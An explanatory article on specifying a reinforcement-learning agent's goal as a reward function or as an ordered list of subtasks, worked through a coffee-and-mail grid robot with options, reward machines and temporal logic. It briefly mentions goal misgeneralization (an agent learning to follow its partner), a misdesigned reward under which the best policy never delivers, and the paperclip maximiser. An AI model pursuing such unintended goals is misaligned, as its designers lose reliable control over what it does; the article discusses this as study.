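# Representing a reinforcement-learning agent's goal as a reward or as a sequence of subtasks

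## Two ways to give a learning agent a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error instead of being shown the right actions. After the agent acts, it receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase future rewards. Engineers have trained Go programs, robots and large language models this way. Designers usually give the agent its goal through these rewards, but they can instead divide the job into subtasks and specify the order in which the agent should finish them. The two approaches overlap, because most systems that accept a list of subtasks convert it into rewards before training starts.

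The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state (for a robot, perhaps its position), the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. Each step also yields a reward, which is a single number. The agent learns by changing its policy, a rule that specifies which action it takes in each state or the probability of taking each action.

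One reward on its own is a poor guide, since a good move may pay off only much later. Researchers therefore add up the rewards along a whole run and usually count later ones for less. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The discounted sum is the return of the run:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the twentieth step adds 0.99 to the power 19, about 0.83, to the return. The same policy can produce different returns on different runs, because chance plays a part. The value of a policy π is its expected return, the average over all the runs it could produce from a starting state s:

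$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \mid S_0 = s\,]$$

The best policy is then one with the highest value from the start. The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can be expressed this way.

### The coffee-and-mail errand

Many papers in this area test their methods on a small simulated office. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses it as a running example. A robot moves up, down, left or right on a grid, picks up coffee or mail by entering the right square, and delivers it by entering the office. Some squares hold decorations (plants in some versions) that break if the robot steps on them. Suppose a designer wants the robot to fetch coffee and then mail, bring both to the office, and never step on a plant.

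To write this goal as a reward, the designer must first decide what the state includes. The robot's position is not enough. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simpler errand, getting coffee and taking it to the office, on a 12-by-9 grid. The robot starts one square to the right of the coffee machine and two squares above the office. If it steps left, steps back and goes down twice, it delivers coffee and earns 1. If it goes straight down twice, it arrives without coffee and earns 0. The last step is identical in both runs, but the reward differs. A Markov reward depends only on the current step (state, action, next state), so this reward is not Markov if the state is only the robot's position.

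The remedy is to put the missing memory into the state. The office in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) has a state that records whether the robot is holding coffee and whether it is holding mail, along with its position. With that richer state the designer can write the goal as a table:

| What happens on the step | Reward | Does the run end? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot enters the office with coffee and mail | 1 | Yes |
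| The robot enters a plant square | 0 | Yes |
| The robot picks up mail while it has no coffee | 0 | Yes |
| Anything else | 0 | No |

Here is the same goal as an ordered list of subtasks, each with its own condition for being finished:

1. Get coffee. This is finished when the robot holds coffee.
2. Get mail. This is finished when the robot holds mail as well.
3. Go to the office. This is finished when the robot enters the office with both.

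Throughout, the robot must not enter a plant square, and picking up the mail early counts as failure.

The list shows the order explicitly. In the table, a reader has to infer it from the third row, where the robot forfeits everything by taking mail first and so does best to take coffee first. Without that row, either order would do, as in the version Toro Icarte and colleagues use when they add mail to their example. The list also shows which subtask the robot is on. The table relies on the same information but includes it in the description of the state.

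The table covers speed and partial success, which the list leaves out. Together with the discount factor, the table determines how much speed matters. At γ = 0.99, delivery on step 20 is worth 0.83 and delivery on step 40 is worth 0.68. The table also determines whether the robot should bring the coffee alone if the mail room is locked. Coffee alone earns 0, and a designer who disagrees can add a row.

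A drawback of this precision is that the designer must pick numbers even where they have no preference. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* builds speed into the reward for finishing, which is 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the allowed steps that the robot has used. The default limit is ten steps per grid square, or 1,080 steps on a 12-by-9 grid, so delivery on step 20 gives a reward of about 0.98 and delivery on step 40 gives about 0.97. Both schemes favour finishing sooner, but at very different strengths, and nothing in the English sentence supports choosing one over the other.

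Designers also tend to add small rewards along the way, say 0.1 for picking up the coffee. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an older distinction between reward that defines the task and reward that serves as "bread crumbs" to speed up learning. Someone who sees 0.1 next to "coffee" in a table cannot tell which kind it is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. The list of subtasks has the same weakness, because it includes "get coffee" only because delivery requires it but doesn't mark it as a means.

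### Where a goal can sit

The table and the list are both specifications, meaning statements of the goal that a designer gives to the training process. Abel and colleagues use a thought experiment to distinguish a specification from what the designer had in mind. A designer, Alice, thinks of a task and then has to express it as a reward from which a learning agent, Bob, can learn. Part of what she had in mind may be lost when she does this.

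Subtasks can also be part of the policy's structure. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) survey agents built this way in *Discovering Temporal Structure*. Some use options (an option is a policy for one subtask together with a rule for when it stops), while others use skills or policies that take a target as an input. The way the designer writes the goal does not determine whether the agent has such parts. Toro Icarte and colleagues write the looser coffee-and-mail errand as a reward machine, a finite automaton that tracks which subtasks are done and gives reward accordingly, and they train different learners on such machines. One learner learns a single policy for the whole errand. Another learns a separate policy for each of the machine's nine transitions and a higher-level policy that chooses among them.

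An agent can also follow an order that its designer didn't specify. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (2024), the agent earns the reward by getting coffee and mail in either order. Its higher-level policy picks whichever order takes fewer steps, so the agent goes for coffee first from one starting position and mail first from another. A person who watched only the coffee-first runs might wrongly conclude that the designer had asked for that order.

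The learned goal is whatever the trained agent's behaviour is in fact directed at. It can differ from the specification even when the specification is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order but learned to follow its partner instead. Finding out what an agent has learned is also hard. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither watching behaviour nor probing internal states yields an objective measure of goal-directedness.

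Many disagreements about goals in reinforcement learning come from confusing these places. "The agent maximises reward" is a fair description of what the training algorithm is set up to achieve. Whether it also describes the learned goal is contested, and the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* denies that it does. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, object to distilling every goal into a reward function, both when people specify goals to machines and when agents set tasks for themselves. Their objection doesn't tell us what a reward-trained agent ends up pursuing. The claim that subtasks make an agent's goal easier to read can lead to the same confusion. The list above is easy to read, but that doesn't show that a robot trained on it is following it.

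### Form and meaning

Comparing a reward table with a list of subtasks requires a test for whether they state the same goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow one from linguistics, which separates the form of a sentence from its meaning. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" differ in form but describe the same event. On this view, rewards are form, and a reward function's meaning is the ranking of policies, from better to worse, that its values produce. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If the designer doubles every reward in a table, every value doubles but the ranking stays the same. Two specifications have the same meaning when they rank all policies alike.

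By this test the table and the list for the robot do not match. Suppose a safe route to the office takes 20 steps, and a shortcut takes 14 steps but carries a 5% chance that the robot slips onto a plant. At γ = 0.99 the safe route has a value of 0.826 and the shortcut has a value of 0.95 × 0.99¹³ = 0.834, so the shortcut is better under the table. The list only sorts runs into successes and failures, so it needs a further rule to rank policies. The obvious rule is the probability of success, which favors the safe route, 100% to 95%. Both versions looked faithful to the same English sentence, but the table allows a shorter route to make up for some risk of stepping on a plant, despite the word "never". A penalty of 1 for stepping on a plant would make the safe route better under the table, but if the risk of slipping were 2%, the shortcut would be better even with that penalty.

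A designer can also change the form of a goal without changing its meaning. Abel and Ho's example is a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, sets the intermediate goal of beating yesterday's time. If only improvement counts, the best plan is to alternate forever between getting slower and improving, so slower times must also count against the runner. Abel and Ho take the general solution from earlier work on reward shaping. The designer gives every state a score, and each step earns a bonus equal to the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one. These bonuses change the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

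A ranking is one way to define what a goal means, and Abel and Ho expect that there are other reasonable ways. They mention philosophers and economists who think some pairs of experiences cannot be compared, which would leave gaps in the ranking. A ranking also applies only to a particular environment. If the only way to an office's mail room leads past the coffee machine, no robot can reach the mail first, so the table with the third row and the table without it rank all policies the same. Opening a second door that lets a robot reach the mail first would make the two rankings differ.

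Abel and Ho also use the distinction to show why combining goals is harder than it looks. They imagine a rat that in one situation has the goal of reaching a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another the goal of reaching the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best path. Averaging the two paths can send the rat straight to the big cheese. The best behaviour for the combined goal is a different path, one that collects both small cheeses on the way. In their notation, with π* for the best policy and ⊕ for combination,

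$$\pi^*_A \oplus \pi^*_B \neq \pi^*_{A \oplus B}$$

The inequality matters for subtasks because "subtask" can mean either a goal or a behaviour. A designer can combine goals by listing the subtasks and leaving the agent to find the best behaviour for the whole list. The designer can also combine behaviours by building the agent out of ready-made policies, one per subtask, but the agent may not perform the whole task well even if each policy is good at its own subtask.

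Abel and Ho compare goal languages by what each can express and what each lets an algorithm do. A comparison of rewards with subtasks also needs to consider how easily people can read the goal. The first question is which rankings of policies a designer can express in each form. The second is whether a person can tell what the goal is by looking at the table, the list or the working agent. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) holds that rewards and values cannot be read as events. The two routes are an example, since nobody could tell from 0.826 and 0.834 which one sometimes ends in a broken plant. The third question is how much training time each form requires, how good the resulting policy is, and how much work it takes people to write and check the goal.

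## A goal as one number to maximise

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that a reward can express any goal. He called this the reward hypothesis and wrote that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...". A scalar is a single number, so a goal with several parts has to be combined into one total.

The phrase "well thought of as" is vague. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) takes it to mean that for every goal there is some reward that ranks policies exactly as the goal does. This claims only that such a reward exists. A reward for "be a good houseguest" might exist even though nobody could write it down, and an agent trained on it might still learn something else. In their lecture slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of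 a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field and need rethinking.

### Pricing a risk to the plants

The main attraction of a reward is that it puts unlike things on one scale. Take the coffee-and-mail robot, with a reward of 1 for delivery, a run that ends with 0 if the robot steps on a plant, and a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose the direct route carries a 10% risk to the plants and a detour carries none. If the direct route takes n steps and the detour takes k more, the detour is better when

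$$0.99^{\,n+k-1} > 0.9 \times 0.99^{\,n-1}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad 0.99^{\,k} > 0.9$$

Ten extra steps give 0.904 and eleven give 0.895, so avoiding the risk is worth at most ten extra steps. The length of the direct route doesn't affect this limit. With a discount factor of 0.999 the limit would be 105 steps, and with 0.9 a single extra step would exactly break even. A designer who thinks ten steps is too few can add a penalty. If the plants stand beside the office door, so that a slip would come on the last step, a penalty of 1 raises the limit to 22. The table contains an exchange rate between risk and extra steps, which the designer may not have considered.

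The designer can write the table without knowing how slippery the floor is. If the risk turns out to be 5%, the break-even point falls to five extra steps, but the table stays the same. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) count this separation of the goal from the mechanics of the environment as an advantage of working with expected values. They also note that expected values allow a reliable comparison of suboptimal policies. A robot that takes 20 steps with a 10% risk scores 0.744, slightly ahead of one that takes 30 steps with a 2% risk, at 0.732.

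Multiplying every reward by 10 wouldn't change any of these break-even points, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking. Adding the same amount to every step can change it, because runs can have different lengths. With an extra 0.1 per step, a robot that wanders forever collects 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, while one that delivers on step 20 collects about 2.6, so the best policy is never to deliver.

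### *Reward is enough* and the reply

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, build a larger thesis about intelligence on the same idea. Sutton is one of the four authors, and in a footnote they warn readers not to confuse it with the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals that rewards can represent. Their own thesis is about the abilities an agent needs in order to pursue any one reward. The argument goes like this:

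1. A reward added up over time can represent a wide variety of goals.
2. Rich environments are so complicated that an agent needs many abilities to earn much reward in them. A squirrel that wants to stay fed has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them.
3. Any behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore show those abilities.
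4. The same is true of many different rewards, including silly ones. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble might have to learn about tides, invent quarrying tools and found a pebble-collecting company.
5. One can therefore understand intelligence, with all its abilities, as serving the maximisation of reward.

These steps do not explain how an agent would come to maximise reward. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will acquire the abilities in practice, but they do not guarantee how much experience this would take. Their leading example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every step before the end of the game. It mastered openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. This is good evidence that one reward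 can produce many abilities, but poor evidence that one number can represent any goal, because winning at Go is already a single clear objective.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that a scalar reward could produce some of these abilities, such as learning and imitation, but they reject limiting the reward to a single number. They argue that most decisions outside board games involve several objectives, and they would give the agent a vector, meaning a list with one number per objective, along with a rule for trading off the objectives. Silver and colleagues had called multi-objective learning a specialised problem. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar version is the special case, because a scalar reward is a vector with one entry.

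Silver and colleagues say that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but weighted sums miss some compromises. Suppose a robot has three routes to the office that take 10, 22 and 30 steps, with risks to the plants of 20%, 10% and 0%. No fixed weights on steps and risk make the 22-step route the best. I don't think this should worry a designer much, because a robot that tosses a coin between the other two routes averages 20 steps at the same 10% risk. The problem remains only if the robot can't randomise or the designer doesn't want it to. Strict priorities are a harder case. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar reproduces the order if the plants come first and speed only breaks ties.

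Critics of the reward hypothesis also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and the weight the brain gives each drive changes, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also criticise the hypothesis but concede that having several drives doesn't defeat it. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and if the weights depend on hunger, the designer can include hunger in the state.

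The practical objections hold regardless of what a scalar can represent. Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. The more convincingly the pebble example explains intelligence, the more worrying it is as a design. They add that people change their minds about trade-offs. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once, but one that has seen only the total has no such knowledge to draw on. They don't claim that a vector reward would make a superhuman agent manageable.

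### Which preferences fit into a reward

Bowling and colleagues replaced the argument over whether the hypothesis is true with an exact list of the conditions under which it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because chance plays a part, the preferences also cover gambles, which yield different histories with given probabilities. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length of run onwards, its gamble over histories is always at least as good. Their theorem is that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

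| Condition | What it requires | An everyday preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good. | Someone can't rank a career in nursing against one in music, and a small pay rise in either doesn't settle it. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | A tenant prefers the larger flat to the closer one, the closer to the cheaper, and the cheaper to the larger. |
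| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of the same third thing leaves their order unchanged. | A parent with one sweet and two children doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | Someone prefers $10 to $5 but would refuse any chance of death, however tiny, to get the larger sum. |
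| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before A and before B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience. | A diner prefers pizza to curry, except after having pizza for lunch. |

All but the last come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that preferences meeting them have a utility function, a number for each outcome whose expected value ranks gambles in order of preference. Bowling and colleagues observe that a designer can already get a reward of a sort from this function by defining the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. But that change may depend on everything that happened before, so the reward need not be Markov.

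Temporal γ-indifference closes the gap. Write u for utility and t·A for "experience t, then A". The condition then amounts to

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues state it in terms of gambles, because preferences arrive without numbers attached. When γ(t) is 1, a fair coin that yields either "t, then A" or plain B must be exactly as good as one that yields either "t, then B" or plain A. The diner fails because a pizza lunch reverses the preference, and no factor between 0 and 1 can do that.

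Penalising variation in the total reward can fail in the same way. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the best choice is the opposite of whatever came first. As with the robot that couldn't remember its coffee, adding the relevant part of the past to the state fixes both failures. Later work on goals that a Markov reward can't express largely concerns what the state leaves out.

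A goal with a budget can violate independence, the condition that mixing the same option into two others leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the designer wants the fewest steps on average with at most a 5% risk of breaking a plant, and the robot carries on after a breakage. A safe 20-step route is better than a 14-step route with a 10% risk, which is over budget. If the designer mixes each route half and half with the safe one, the safe route stays the same, but the other mixture averages 17 steps at a 5% risk. That mixture is within budget and faster, so the order flips. If these are the only two routes, this coin toss between them is also the best policy under the budget, whereas with a scalar reward in a Markov decision process there is always a best policy that involves no randomness. Hamidi and Deacon argue that animals have goals with budgets like this, such as gathering food while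 keeping danger within survivable limits.

The word "never" in the rule about plants violates continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues call the pattern "Safety First", meaning that any gamble with some chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe gamble. No single penalty produces this ordering at every level of risk. In an office with plants beside the door, where the agent can take a risky 14-step shortcut or a safe 20-step route, a penalty of about 2 is enough to make the safe route better when the risk is 2%. At a risk of 0.1% the penalty has to be about 58, and it keeps growing as the risk shrinks. In one known office, a large enough penalty will make the right policy optimal, but the designer has to know how small the risks can get.

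Preferences of this kind can still be expressed in numbers. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers compared like words in a dictionary, so a later entry matters only if all the earlier ones tie. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to step-by-step rewards. For the robot, the first entry would be the chance that the plants survive and the second would be the ordinary return. A robot that followed this ordering strictly would accept a million-step detour to cut the risk to the plants from 0.001% to 0.0009%. Few people who say a robot must "never" harm an office plant mean it that strictly, though they might if they were talking about a human life.

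The case against completeness is less convincing as an objection to rewards for machines. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally happy with an apple or a banana from having no preference at all, and cite justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers think nobody can compare. Hamidi and Deacon add that evolution produces grass and grasshoppers, with neither ranked above the other. Even if that is true of evolution, a single animal could still be able to rank every pair of outcomes. A designer who can't rank two outcomes has a problem, though, because any scalar reward will rank them anyway.

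Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate conditions like these. Bowling and colleagues answer that expressing a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. Vector rewards can express more goals than scalar rewards, but the theorem implies that every extra goal breaks at least one of the five conditions. The remaining dispute is whether designers ever have good reason to want such goals. It seems to me that they sometimes do, for strict safety priorities and risk budgets.

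### The Bellman equation

For preferences that meet all five conditions, the theorem gives the utility of a run one step at a time:

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here t is the next step and h is everything after it. The reward r is unique except that the designer may multiply it by any positive number. The discount can vary from step to step. A discount of 0 on entering the office means that nothing afterwards counts, so the "Does the run end?" column in the robot's reward table was a column of discounts. If the discount were 1 while the robot waits for a lift, waiting would not reduce the value of later rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already derived a reward plus a multiplier on later rewards from the assumption that past events don't affect preferences about what comes next. They needed a stronger assumption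 to get a plain sum of rewards.

This step-by-step form is what makes rewards practical to compute with. Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s, and p(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads to state s′. With a constant discount,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\,\big]$$

In the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, the value of a state is the reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the possible outcomes. A state that ends the run has a value of 0.

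Suppose the robot has both coffee and mail and stands at a fork. One way leads past the plants to a square next to the office, with a 10% chance of a slip. That square is worth 1, because the next step earns the reward, so going past the plants is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.891. The other way leads to a square five safe steps from the office, which is worth 0.99⁴ = 0.961, so going around is worth 0.99 × 0.961 = 0.951. The robot should therefore go around, and 0.951 becomes the fork's value when calculating the values of squares that lead to it. The robot needs to consider only the values of neighbouring squares, not whole routes.

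Using the equation saves a great deal of computation. A 12-by-9 office has 108 squares, and the robot may or may not be holding coffee and may or may not be holding mail, which makes 432 states. With four actions in each state, there are about 10²⁶⁰ policies that involve no randomness. Instead of comparing them all, an algorithm can start with rough values for the 432 states and apply the equation to each state repeatedly until the values settle. When the probabilities are unknown, many reinforcement-learning algorithms use the same equation to improve their estimates from experience.

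Other ways of stating goals can lose some of this convenience. Shakerinava and colleagues find that the best policies under dictionary-style rewards keep many of the useful properties of the scalar case, while those under risk budgets do not. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers arguably settled on the rules for adding up rewards in the standard definition of value because those rules make value easy to compute.

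## A goal as a sequence of subtasks

The list of subtasks for the coffee-and-mail robot contains no numbers, so an algorithm that learns by increasing its return can't use it directly. Designers can instead build the agent from smaller policies, such as one that fetches coffee and another that fetches mail. They can also write the order of the subtasks in a formal language and use software to turn it into rewards. Or they can give the agent a model that predicts how each subtask will end, and have it search for a sequence that works.

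### Options

Besides its policy and its stopping rule, an option has a condition for when it may start. Klissarov and colleagues write the three parts as a triple:

$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

Here 𝓘 is the set of states in which the agent may start the option, π is the option's policy, and β(s) is the probability that the option stops in state s. For the robot, "get coffee" could be available whenever the robot has no coffee. Its policy heads for the coffee machine, and β is 0 until the robot holds coffee and 1 from then on. "Get mail" and "go to the office" have the same form. A higher policy chooses among the three, usually in a loop:

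1. The higher policy takes the current state and picks an option, say "get coffee".
2. The option's policy chooses every move until the option stops.
3. The higher policy takes the new state and picks again.

Suppose getting coffee takes 6 steps, getting mail takes 8 and reaching the office takes 6. The robot makes 20 moves, but the higher policy makes only three decisions. To value a decision, the agent treats the option as one long action. Its value is the discounted reward the robot collects along the way, plus the value of what follows multiplied by γ to the power of the option's length. At γ = 0.99, the coffee and mail options yield no reward and multiply the value of what follows by 0.941 and 0.923. The office option earns the reward of 1 on its sixth step, which is worth 0.951 when the option starts. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.826, the same value the agent would get by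 counting all 20 moves one at a time.

The triple does not include an option's purpose. Designers often give each option its own reward, such as 1 for picking up the coffee, and train the option's policy on that. Klissarov and colleagues call this an option reward, and older work calls it a pseudo-reward. It comes from inside the agent and is separate from the reward for the errand. But an option's policy can also come from demonstrations or handwritten code, and then the option involves no reward.

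The higher policy learns to pick coffee before mail only because the reward table gives 0 to a run that takes the mail first. The options therefore don't encode the order in the designer's list. With the same three options but a table that penalized taking coffee first, the robot would learn to start with the mail.

A designer can build the order of subtasks into the agent by writing a partial program, which fixes some decisions and leaves the rest to learning. Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell proposed this in 1997 under the name "hierarchies of abstract machines". For example, the program might require a robot to get coffee, then get the mail, then go to the office, and leave it to learn only the routes and which of two coffee machines to use. The robot learns the best policy that obeys the program, so it can't get the mail first, whatever the reward.

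Agents can also look for subtasks themselves. One early method, by Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto, scores each state by how typical it is of successful runs and how untypical of failed ones:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{i\,\in\,\text{successes}} m_i(s) \;\times \prod_{j\,\in\,\text{failures}} \big(1 - m_j(s)\big)$$

Here mᵢ(s) is the share of run i that the agent spent in state s. A state's score rises with time spent there in successful runs and falls with time spent there in failed ones. States with high scores become targets for new options. The coffee square could score well, because every successful delivery includes it. A doorway could also score well if successful runs cross it and failed runs seldom reach it. The agent would then have an option for going to the doorway, even though nobody listed that as a subtask.

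### Managers and workers

In 1993 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning, in which a "manager" policy sets subgoals and a "worker" policy tries to reach them. According to *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), the manager learns from the reward for the task, while the worker learns from a separate reward for progress towards the current subgoal.

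On the coffee-and-mail errand, the manager might first set the subgoal "hold coffee". When the robot picks up the coffee, the worker gets 1 and the manager gets 0. The same happens with "hold mail". When the robot enters the office with both, the worker gets 1 for the third time and the manager gets its only reward.

Suppose the manager sets "hold mail" first. The worker fetches the mail and gets a reward of 1, but the run ends in failure and the manager gets 0. The run therefore counts as a success in the worker's training and as a failure only in the manager's. Dayan and Hinton's managers also use a coarser description of the world than their workers do. A manager's input might include only the room the robot is in, while the worker's includes the exact square.

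This is close to a set of options with their own rewards. In practice, though, the worker is often a single goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which takes the subgoal g as an input. An agent built from options might instead have a separate policy for each subtask. Klissarov and colleagues define a goal in this setting as a triple: a description g, a reward function for reaching it, and a function that determines whether to continue. For "hold coffee", the reward is 1 when the robot picks up coffee, and the continuation function drops to 0 at the same moment. Because the robot uses one network for every subgoal, practice at reaching the coffee machine can also help it reach the square beside the machine.

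Many goal-conditioned agents treat every state as a possible subgoal. The manager may then send the worker to a particular square in the corridor, and the subgoal doesn't show whether the trip is for coffee, mail or something else.

Qian and colleagues use the division of labour to pass on instructions about how to do a job. A designer describes the wanted behaviour in English, and a language model writes two extra reward functions, one for each level:

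$$\text{manager: } r_{opt}(s,o) + \tilde r_H(o^-,s,o) \qquad \text{worker: } r_p(s,o,a) + \tilde r_L(s,o,a)$$

The first term in each sum is the usual reward, for the task or for the subgoal, and the second is the extra one. The manager's extra reward depends on both the previous subtask o⁻ and the next one, o, so it can favour starting on the mail straight after the coffee. The worker's extra reward depends on the current subtask, so it could penalise walking beside the plants during the delivery but not on the way to the mail room. An ordinary reward on states and actions can't do this unless the state records which subtask the robot is on.

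### Reward machines

A reward machine puts the order of the subtasks in the specification, where both people and programs can inspect it. The designer first chooses a set of events, which for the robot are coffee, mail, office and plant. A labelling function L then reports which of these events occur on each step. In the simpler of the two versions that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, the machine itself is

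$$(U,\ u_0,\ F,\ \delta_u,\ \delta_r)$$

The finite set U contains the machine's working states. The machine starts in one of them, u₀, and the run ends when it reaches any state in F. The functions δᵤ and δᵣ both take the current machine state and the latest events; δᵤ gives the next machine state, and δᵣ gives a reward. In the more general version, δᵣ gives a reward function for each machine state, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much energy a move uses.

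For the ordered errand, the machine needs three working states and two final ones:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| Nothing yet | Mail | Failed | 0 |
| Has coffee | Mail | Has both | 0 |
| Has both | Office | Done | 1 |
| Any working state | Plant | Failed | 0 |
| Any working state | Anything else | No change | 0 |

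The errand can be drawn as a line of three circles with arrows labelled "coffee", "mail" and "office". Each circle also has an arrow to "failed". Parac and colleagues' definition distinguishes "done" from "failed" by making the first an accepting state and the second a rejecting state. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, both are final states and differ only in their reward.

The robot's position alone doesn't determine the reward, but the pair of position s and machine state u does. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that these pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard learner can run on them. One such learner is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the pair (s, u) and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step goes like this:

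1. The robot is in the pair (s, u) and takes an action a, usually the one with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.
2. The environment moves the robot to s′.
3. The labelling function reports the events, and the machine moves to u′ and outputs a reward r.
4. The learner moves its old estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the new pair:

$$q(s,u,a) \leftarrow q(s,u,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a') - q(s,u,a)\,\big]$$

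The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. If the run has just ended, the learner leaves out the term for the new pair.

Suppose the robot is to the right of the coffee machine, in the machine state "nothing yet", and steps left. The event is coffee, the machine state changes to "has coffee", and the reward is 0. If the learner already estimates that the robot can finish the errand from there in 14 steps, the new pair of position and machine state has a value of 0.99¹³ = 0.878, and the target is 0.99 × 0.878 = 0.869. With α = 0.1 and an old estimate of 0, the new estimate is 0.087. The learner keeps a separate estimate for the same step in the machine state "has coffee", where stepping left usually wastes time.

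Pairing each of the office's 108 squares with each of the machine's three working states gives 324 combinations, compared with the 432 states counted earlier. The total is lower because a robot with mail but no coffee has already failed.

### Temporal logic

A machine for a longer task can have dozens of states, which makes it tedious to draw by hand. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a more compact language for the same kind of goal. It adds a few operators about time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) explains the main ones. "φ U ψ" (until) means that ψ becomes true at some step and φ is true at every step before it. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, means that φ is true at some step, and "always φ", written □φ, that it is true at every step.

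The ordered errand is then

$$(\neg \text{plant} \wedge \neg \text{mail})\ \mathsf{U}\ \Big(\text{coffee} \wedge \big(\neg \text{plant}\ \mathsf{U}\ (\text{mail} \wedge (\neg \text{plant}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{office}))\big)\Big)$$

Read from the left, this means: no plant and no mail until coffee, then no plant until mail, then no plant until the office. The looser errand, with coffee and mail in either order, follows a pattern that Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, use for a robot that collects wood and iron before going to a factory:

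$$\Diamond(\text{coffee} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{office}) \wedge \Diamond(\text{mail} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{office})$$

One visit to the office after collecting both items satisfies both halves.

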